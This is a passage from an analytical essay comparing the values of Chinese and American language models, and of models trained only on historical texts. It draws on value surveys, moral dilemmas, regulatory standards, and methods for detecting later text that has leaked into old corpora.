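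The two governments make different demands. Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination by race, faith, sex, age and several other characteristics. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research that doesn't reach the public.

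*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a national standard that turns these demands into tests. It took effect in November 2025, and Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it. It lists 31 kinds of risk and requires companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must contain none of the risks. This applies to the model's direct output, so a company can't meet the requirement just by filtering answers afterwards. Companies also need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

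The standard allows foreign training data if the company combines it "reasonably" with domestic data. The rules therefore do not require separate corpora.

Many of the listed risks would also concern an American company. Discussing a 2024 forerunner of the standard, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that other countries widely recognise risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, but that guidelines on discussing China's political system and history are specific to the censored Chinese internet. Neither the measures nor the standard's list of risks mentions divorce, corporal punishment or homosexuality, so they give Chinese companies no explicit reason to make their models answer differently from American ones on these subjects.

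### Twenty models and two populations

Haslett and colleagues tested ten American models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and ten Chinese ones, from companies including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They used two surveys that thousands of people had already answered.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One statement, for example, is that children should learn loyalty to their country. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The researchers also took 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10. The human answers to these questions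 came from 2,808 people in China and 2,357 in the United States.

The researchers gave each survey to each model 20 times per condition and averaged the answers. They then rescaled every person's and every model's ratings to have the same mean and spread, so that a tendency to give high ratings overall would not affect the comparison. After rescaling, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation.

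To separate the effect of the respondents' nationality from that of the model's origin, they fitted the equation

similarity = a + bN + cO + dNO

where N is ½ for Chinese respondents and −½ for American ones, and O is ½ for Chinese models and −½ for American ones. The gap between a model's similarity to Chinese respondents and its similarity to American respondents is then b + dO. On the World Values Survey questions, b was −0.30 and d was 0.03. The gap was therefore −0.315 for American models and −0.285 for Chinese ones, so Chinese origin removed only about a tenth of it. On the moral questionnaire, b was about −0.18, and the model's origin had no detectable effect on the gap.

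Five models refused every time to answer some of the World Values Survey questions, such as the one about abortion, so the survey figures come from the other 15 models, eight of them Chinese.

Asking in Chinese did not close the gap. The −0.30 already comes from comparing Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, and American respondents with their answers in English. Haslett and colleagues also tested every combination of language and assigned nationality. On the survey questions, using a group's language raised a model's similarity to that group by 0.042, and telling the model that it belonged to the group's nation raised it by 0.038. If these effects simply add up, a model answering in Chinese as a Chinese citizen would have a noticeably smaller gap of about −0.22, but would still answer more like an American.

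Haslett and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Xuelin Liu and others (2024), which found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist values. Its only human sample was 30 Chinese students, so it couldn't show which country's people each model resembled. It also tested older models, and American and Chinese models may have become more alike since then.

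### Which questions produce the gap

When Haslett and colleagues removed the statements about care from the moral questionnaire, the gap shrank by 0.056, or about a third. American respondents and models from both countries rated these statements above all others, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Removing the statements about loyalty or authority widened the gap. The models' answers on those subjects were less distinctively American.

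On the World Values Survey, the largest reductions came from removing the questions about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits illegally. The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and illegal benefit claims. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese companies had trained their models towards Chinese public opinion.

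Haslett and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training could explain the result for care, since avoiding harm is part of caring for people. It explains attitudes to casual sex less well, unless the people who define harm already hold liberal views about sex. The researchers present these causes as speculation because the companies keep much about their models secret.

### Does an American lean count against convergence?

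As with individual people, we can split each nation's average profile into a part m that everyone shares and the nation's own deviation, so the average is m + a for Americans and m + c for Chinese people. The simplest version of convergence predicts that a model learns only m. Such a model would be equally similar to both averages if the two deviations were equally large. If models are consistently more similar to the American average, that therefore suggests they learned part of a as well.

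A defender of convergence can reply that the deviations may differ in size. Suppose that across the questions m has a variance of 1, a has a variance of 0.25 and c has a variance of 1, and that a and c are both uncorrelated with m. A model that had learned exactly m would correlate at 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with the American average and at 1/√2, or 0.71, with the Chinese one. It would look American only because Americans were closer to the human norm.

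This reply requires Americans to be unusually typical of humanity, and there is some evidence that they aren't. In Schwartz and Bardi's two North American samples, students' values correlated with the international average at 0.93, barely above the typical figure of 0.91. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites research covering more than a hundred countries, in which models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies. It would be surprising if the values of a single cultural region matched the average of humanity.

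The questionnaire may also exaggerate the gap. People in different countries may describe themselves differently even when they have similar values. Rescaling corrects for a general preference for high or low numbers, but not for modesty about one's own kindness. Such modesty could lower the Chinese ratings for care without any difference in how people treat one another.

Another problem is that Haslett and colleagues compared models with individuals, who may vary more or answer less consistently in one sample than in the other. Suppose a model correlates at 0.9 with both national averages. If individual Americans correlate with their own average at 0.4 and individual Chinese respondents with theirs at 0.2, and individuals' deviations from their average are unrelated to the model's answers, the model will correlate with the individuals at 0.36 and 0.18. That gap of 0.18 is about the size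 of the one on the moral questionnaire, even though the model correlates equally with both national averages.

The moral questionnaire results show a sign of this problem, because the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues checked that the gap was larger for every model than for this average profile. But the model in the example would also pass this check, so the check doesn't rule out uneven variation among respondents.

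The World Values Survey result is harder to dismiss. There, the average Chinese profile was closer to Chinese respondents, as it should be. The questions are also about other people's actions rather than the respondent's own character, and the differences run in both directions, with Chinese respondents stricter about sex and more lenient about corporal punishment. A general answering habit would not obviously produce that pattern. Comparing the models directly with the two national averages would still be a better measure of how American the models are.

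The best remaining defense of convergence is to limit the claim to values common to all people. Views on homosexuality and corporal punishment were always unlikely to be among them, since Chinese and American respondents disagree about both. Models could have learned the common values by convergence and the contested ones from American sources. The comparison would then be evidence against convergence only for the contested values, and would not settle how models acquired the common ones.

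### Dilemmas in which both options are right

Dilemmas between two good things show more about priorities than questions about a single action do. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese and Western models partly on such dilemmas. Its dilemma results come from Yuan and others (2024), so they cover older models, including Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, the models chose truth over loyalty in 93 per cent of cases, long-term over short-term considerations in 84 per cent, and the community over the individual in 72 per cent.

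Models from both countries had these preferences. The most advanced models rarely changed their choice even when the researchers added a bad consequence to it and a good one to the alternative. The comparison included no human respondents, so we can't say whose priorities the models had. But the preference for the community over the individual doesn't fit the usual picture of American individualism, so "American values" may be too simple a description of what the models share.

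Liu and colleagues also describe dilemmas that become more severe over five steps. The importance of care stayed stable in both groups, while models differed more and more about authority. The steadiness of a model's priorities did not depend on its country. The priorities of Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4-Air were steady, while those of Llama and DeepSeek fluctuated.

Another part of the comparison tested how well models could reproduce the range of answers that people in each country give to value surveys. The ordinary assistant version of Llama 3 8B was closer to American respondents, while Llama-3-Chinese-8B, which had additional Chinese training, was much closer to Chinese respondents. This suggests that the training data matters more than the nationality of the company that built the original model, although a model can imitate a population's answers without sharing its values.

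A newer test seems to show close agreement between Chinese and American models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek and four American models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and offences against liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. When they averaged each model's choices over six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. DeepSeek's ranking fell between theirs and Grok's, differing from each by a different swap of two neighbouring items.

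The individual choices were less stable than the averages suggest. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or left no clear ranking. DeepSeek's averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets of choices behind it. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created the appearance of a stable moral hierarchy.

Averaging alone can't explain why the models' hierarchies matched, though. Seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and only seven of those are identical to a given order or one neighbouring swap away from it. Unrelated noise would therefore produce a match this close about once in 720 attempts. The models probably do share a tendency to consider physical harm worst, as did most people in an earlier study. But a shared tendency in the averages is much weaker than a shared set of priorities that each model applies from one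 choice to the next.

### DeepSeek on bribery and whistleblowing

The clearest difference between Chinese and American models is in how they judge dealings with institutions. Powdthavee asked six models, including DeepSeek V3, in nine languages to rate how acceptable various actions were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some scenarios involved institutions: bribery or extortion by officials, civil disobedience, whistleblowing, favouring relatives, and tax evasion. Others were purely personal, such as lying to a friend. The table compares DeepSeek's average ratings with those of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok in the first of two experiments.

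| Scenarios | DeepSeek | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Institutional, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Personal, in Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |

DeepSeek was stricter than the American models about institutional conduct in both languages, but the difference was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.48 against 0.23). In Mandarin it was also more lenient about personal conduct, so it was not simply stricter in general.

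The second experiment used new scenarios and replicated only part of the result. DeepSeek was again stricter than the American models about institutional conduct in Mandarin. A randomly chosen American rating would be higher than a randomly chosen DeepSeek rating about 58 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The difference for personal conduct was too small to distinguish from chance.

Powdthavee attributes the strictness to political moderation and cites research by Pan and Xu (2026) on censorship in models from China. This explanation fits the Chinese rules, since approval of civil disobedience could easily look like a threat to social stability. However, if the rules caused the strictness, it should be greatest for civil disobedience and weakest for favouring relatives, and the comparison can't show whether it was because it pools all five kinds of scenario. DeepSeek and GPT-4o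 also refused some of the institutional scenarios in Mandarin, which may have affected their averages. DeepSeek is also only one company's model and can't represent all Chinese developers.

Across all six models, answers in Mandarin and Danish were very similar when the scenarios left it unclear whether the institutions worked properly, even though China and Denmark are further apart than any other pair of countries in the study on indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. Five of the six models were American, so this mainly shows that writing to a model in a country's language doesn't make it adopt that country's outlook.

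### Where a state or developer pushes

The values of Chinese and American models seem to differ mainly where a government or company has a reason to change them. The evidence is uneven because the main example of a difference comes from one model, while the examples of similarity come from many.

| Subject | Likely pressure in training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery, whistleblowing, civil disobedience | Chinese rules on political content | Powdthavee: DeepSeek is stricter, especially in Mandarin |
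| Homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment | No explicit Chinese rule | Haslett and colleagues: both groups are closer to Americans |
| Care and physical harm | Harmlessness training in both countries | Haslett and colleagues, Wasson and colleagues: both groups give them high priority |
| Truth against loyalty | Probably honesty training in both countries | Liu and colleagues: both groups prefer truth |

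Convergent value formation can explain this pattern if a model gets its default values from human data and later training changes a few of them. But the defaults on contested subjects are closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion, and a structure common to all human writing shouldn't favour either side of a disagreement between two large populations. Defenders of convergence would have to attribute the lean to the larger share of American or English-language writing in the corpora, which is the shared bias explanation.

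Shared bias predicts the American lean more directly. If Chinese and American models learned from the same English web pages and were trained as assistants in similar ways, they should be alike except where Chinese rules intervene. Shared bias also fits the change in Llama after additional Chinese training. On this view, companies in both countries push their models in the same direction on care and honesty, so it is misleading to say that nobody pushes on these values. The near-identical scenario choices of the five American and five Chinese models that Huang and colleagues tested could have the same cause.

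Questions on which Chinese and American people agree cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Both populations presumably consider terrorism wrong, so a model would learn this from either country's writing, whether or not its developer had copied a competitor. A better comparison would use questions that divide the two populations and that no content rule covers. Researchers could put these questions to a capable model trained almost entirely on Chinese writing, with Chinese example answers and no text from American assistants. If its answers were closer to those of Chinese respondents, shared training sources would best explain the American lean of today's Chinese models. If its answers were still closer to those of Americans, shared sources could not be the reason.

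## Models trained only on old texts

A model trained only on text from before a certain date avoids two of the problems with comparing Chinese and American models. Its corpus shares almost nothing with the modern web and contains no text generated by AI assistants, because none existed yet. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, argue that today's models are all closely related because developers train them on the web, either directly or through other models' outputs. They ask how much of what we know about language models is about human language and culture in general, and how much is about the web.

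The separation is not complete, because modern corpora include some old books. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked for this overlap as part of *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. They removed 60 names from passages in 16 little-known books and asked four modern models to supply them. All 240 answers were wrong. Modern models have presumably read Dickens and the Bible, but they seem to retain little from obscure books.

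Convergent value formation predicts that a capable model trained only on old texts will agree with modern models on a core of values found in nearly all human writing, such as disapproval of cruelty and cheating. It does not predict agreement on questions where people have since changed their minds. If modern models are similar only because they share sources, a model trained on old texts should resemble them much less, and its values should match those of the period its texts come from.

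### Four historical models

Levine and colleagues trained talkie-1930 on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose corpus comes almost entirely from books in Harvard's library. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small models trained on Polish text, most of it from periodicals. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes training on 12,262 books in classical Chinese.

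| Model | Language | Period of the text | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | English | To the end of 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | Polish | 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | 349 million |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | Before 1840 | 1.2 billion | 983 million |

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie-1930 on web pages, with the same architecture and computing budget, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the corpus. Underwood and colleagues gave both models questions with one or more answers from period texts and several wrong or anachronistic ones, and recorded which answer each model assigned the highest probability. On questions that called for a passage from a particular social perspective, talkie-1930 chose a period answer 24.9 per cent of the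 time and its twin 13.6 per cent. Neither score is impressive, since guessing among one right and three to seven wrong answers would give between 12.5 and 25 per cent. The gap was clearer on questions about missing sentences and phrases, where talkie-1930 scored 39.5 per cent and its twin 18.2 per cent.

### Checking for later text

Later text can enter a historical corpus through modern introductions, library notes and wrong dates. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, and traced this to a series that the library had dated by the year it began. For a first corpus, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century.

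Developers can search the corpus for signs of later writing. Kocur looked for dates after 1918, modern publishers' notices and words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", and removed 3,733 documents, including some duplicates. Up to 0.38 per cent of the remaining text may still be later writing, mostly modern translations of old books.

They can also test the finished model. Luo and colleagues gave several models descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated

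bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the description. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2, and less expected text scores higher. For historical models the scores rose around the cutoff date, while those of a modern Llama model stayed roughly flat.

Liu applied a similar measure to Chinese histories compiled after 1840. Lüshi-1840's score, relative to a modern model's, was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The same ratio was about 1 for modern general-purpose models. The rise began before 1840 because the court records that make up much of the later part of the corpus stop in 1820.

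A third check is to ask the model about later events. One version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 0.6 per cent of events after 1913. It did so for only 20.3 per cent of earlier events, so a failure to answer doesn't prove that the corpus omits an event. If the model recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, and none of its answers were lucky guesses, about 3 per cent (0.6/20.3) of the later events had leaked into the corpus.

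None of these methods detects values well. A sermon from 1950 may mention no event or invention that would reveal its date, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 could have escaped their tests. Liu knew that the Chinese corpus still contained later material, such as 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. None of the tests on the model revealed it. Even a small amount of later text could matter, as a small amount did in Tice and colleagues' experiment with documents about aligned AIs.

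Leaks of modern text into the training data should usually make a historical model more like modern ones, so they could explain why the two agree but can't easily explain why they disagree.

### Twelve moral questions

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) compared the moral verdicts of talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 as part of an experiment on whether talking to talkie-1930 would weaken the common belief that earlier generations were more moral. Each of 240 participants talked to one of the two models and tried to predict its verdicts on four moral questions. Participants also rated how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those assigned to talkie-1930, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those assigned to GPT-5.5.

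The researchers took questions from old opinion surveys, kept only those that made sense in both eras, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. One described a married woman who takes a job although her husband earns enough for both of them, and stopped just before the judgment. Each model completed the sentences with a one-word judgment and then gave a reason. The researchers sampled each model 25 times per question and generally counted the side it took most often as its answer.

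The twelve questions concerned:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- the death penalty, the physical punishment of children, and police permits for buying guns

Talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Yakura and colleagues print only three of talkie-1930's verdicts and none of GPT-5.5's. Talkie-1930 called both the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable". It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences prevent harmony.

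Noise is unlikely to explain so much disagreement. Two models that chose sides at random would disagree on six questions on average, and on ten or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Talkie-1930 also approved of executions and spanking, so it did not disapprove of everything, which might also have made it disagree with a modern model on most of these subjects.

The result fits the prediction that values follow the period, but only for contested questions. Pollsters rarely ask about things everyone agrees on. When choosing the four questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972, the researchers also favoured ones on which public opinion had changed most. A question about whether cruelty is wrong was unlikely to be chosen. The experiment therefore doesn't test for the common core of values that convergent value formation predicts.

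GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore involve verdicts it would not normally give. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie-1930 in size and training as well as in the age of its corpus. Yakura and colleagues recommend using talkie's modern twin for a closer comparison.

It is also unclear whether talkie-1930 expressed the opinions of its time. Its verdicts agreed with the majority in Gallup polls on five of eight questions, and random guessing would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The polls date from after 1935, so they are an imperfect guide to opinion in 1930.

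No study seems to have given a historical model a full values questionnaire, or a forced-choice test like the one in *Utility Engineering*.

### Prejudice in the Polish models

Kocur documented period prejudice in the Polish models' writing. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", a heading typical of the period, the 107-million-parameter model continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory figures: 700,000 foreign Jews in one place and, a few lines away, 82,000 in the whole province.

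Since that prompt names the subject, Kocur also tried openings that mention no group. Of the largest model's 2,577 continuations, 12.4 per cent referred to a national, ethnic or religious group. Of the 32 of these that were read by hand, three were prejudiced. That suggests about 1.2 per cent of all the continuations were prejudiced, but with so few readings the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4 to 3 per cent. Five modern language models that judged a similar set gave rates differing by a factor of 6.3, so Kocur relied on the hand count.

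The prejudice almost certainly comes from the corpus, because Polish print of the time contained a lot of it. But a base model that continues a newspaper column is imitating a kind of writer, and a modern base model might continue the same heading in the same way. Kocur compared the historical models with modern Polish ones on vocabulary and spelling but reports no comparison of their prejudice. The results therefore don't show how much the historical models' default judgments differ from those of modern models.

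### Size, sources and modern tutors

Historical models are small, and weak models give noisy answers, which makes them look less similar to other models than they are. Poorly transcribed training text adds to this problem. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised that figure to about 70 per cent.

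The wording of a question can also put either old-text or modern models at a disadvantage. Talkie-1930 responded to the phrase "For a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant childbirth, so Yakura and colleagues added "deliberately". Luo and colleagues measured the effect of style by having models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Rewriting the scenes in older prose raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent and lowered Qwen3 4B's from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. A values questionnaire should therefore use both old and modern wording.

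Even a capable historical model would mostly learn the values of people who published. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving texts over-represent literate and well-connected people, and libraries narrow the sample further. Four fifths of Kocur's corpus comes from a single digital library in Kraków. If a model trained on texts up to 1913 ranks deference above fairness, this may reflect the people who wrote the books in Harvard's library more than the population of the time.

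Post-training can reintroduce modern values. Levine and colleagues began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to its period. After reinforcement learning, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in lists, as modern assistants often do. If the finished assistant agreed with modern models about honesty, this could be because Claude was used in its training.

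It is unclear whether this affected the twelve verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues describe their historical model as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another. If they used the instruction-tuned version, its ten disagreements are more striking, because they remained after training with a modern tutor.

Luo and colleagues minimized modern influence by taking TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents. Apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", every word in an answer had to appear in its source passage. Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and a language model helped select which examples to keep. A modern model's preferences could therefore affect which opinions TypewriterLM learned to repeat, although the opinions themselves would still come from the old documents.

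### A comparison across periods and languages

In a better experiment, researchers would train base models with the same architecture and number of parameters on texts from several periods and languages, then ask them all the same questions about values. Liu has done something similar on a small scale, with three 294-million-parameter Chinese models that differ only in when their corpora end. Researchers running the larger experiment would fine-tune each model only on material from its own period, or skip fine-tuning and have the base models complete sentences.

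The questions should include some that nearly all societies answer alike, some that divide them, and some with no best answer. Asking each question in several ways would let researchers correct for noise. Training each model more than once, from different random starting weights, would show how much models differ even when they learn from the same text.

The scarcity of old text makes it hard to match the models in size. Kocur uses a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, the Polish corpus supports a model of about 335 million parameters and the Chinese one only about 62 million. Liu trained a much larger model by going through the same text nearly five times. Kocur's 107-million-parameter model loses track of a scene within a few lines, and models this small may not have preferences consistent enough to measure. Larger models are possible in English. Levine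 and colleagues expect to collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But English models alone can't show whether a value is common to unrelated traditions.

The most informative comparison might be between two historical models, one trained on English text from before 1840 and the other on Chinese text from the same period. Suppose that, after correction for noise, their answers correlate at 0.6, while those of modern English and Chinese models correlate at 0.9. The two old corpora would have very few texts or authors in common, so the 0.6 would be good evidence of convergent value formation. The higher figure for modern models could come from shared web pages and similar assistant training, or from English and Chinese speakers having become more alike since 1840. Surveys of people living today could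 help to separate these explanations. If the average answers of English and Chinese speakers also correlated at only 0.6, the modern models' extra agreement would probably come from their shared sources and training.
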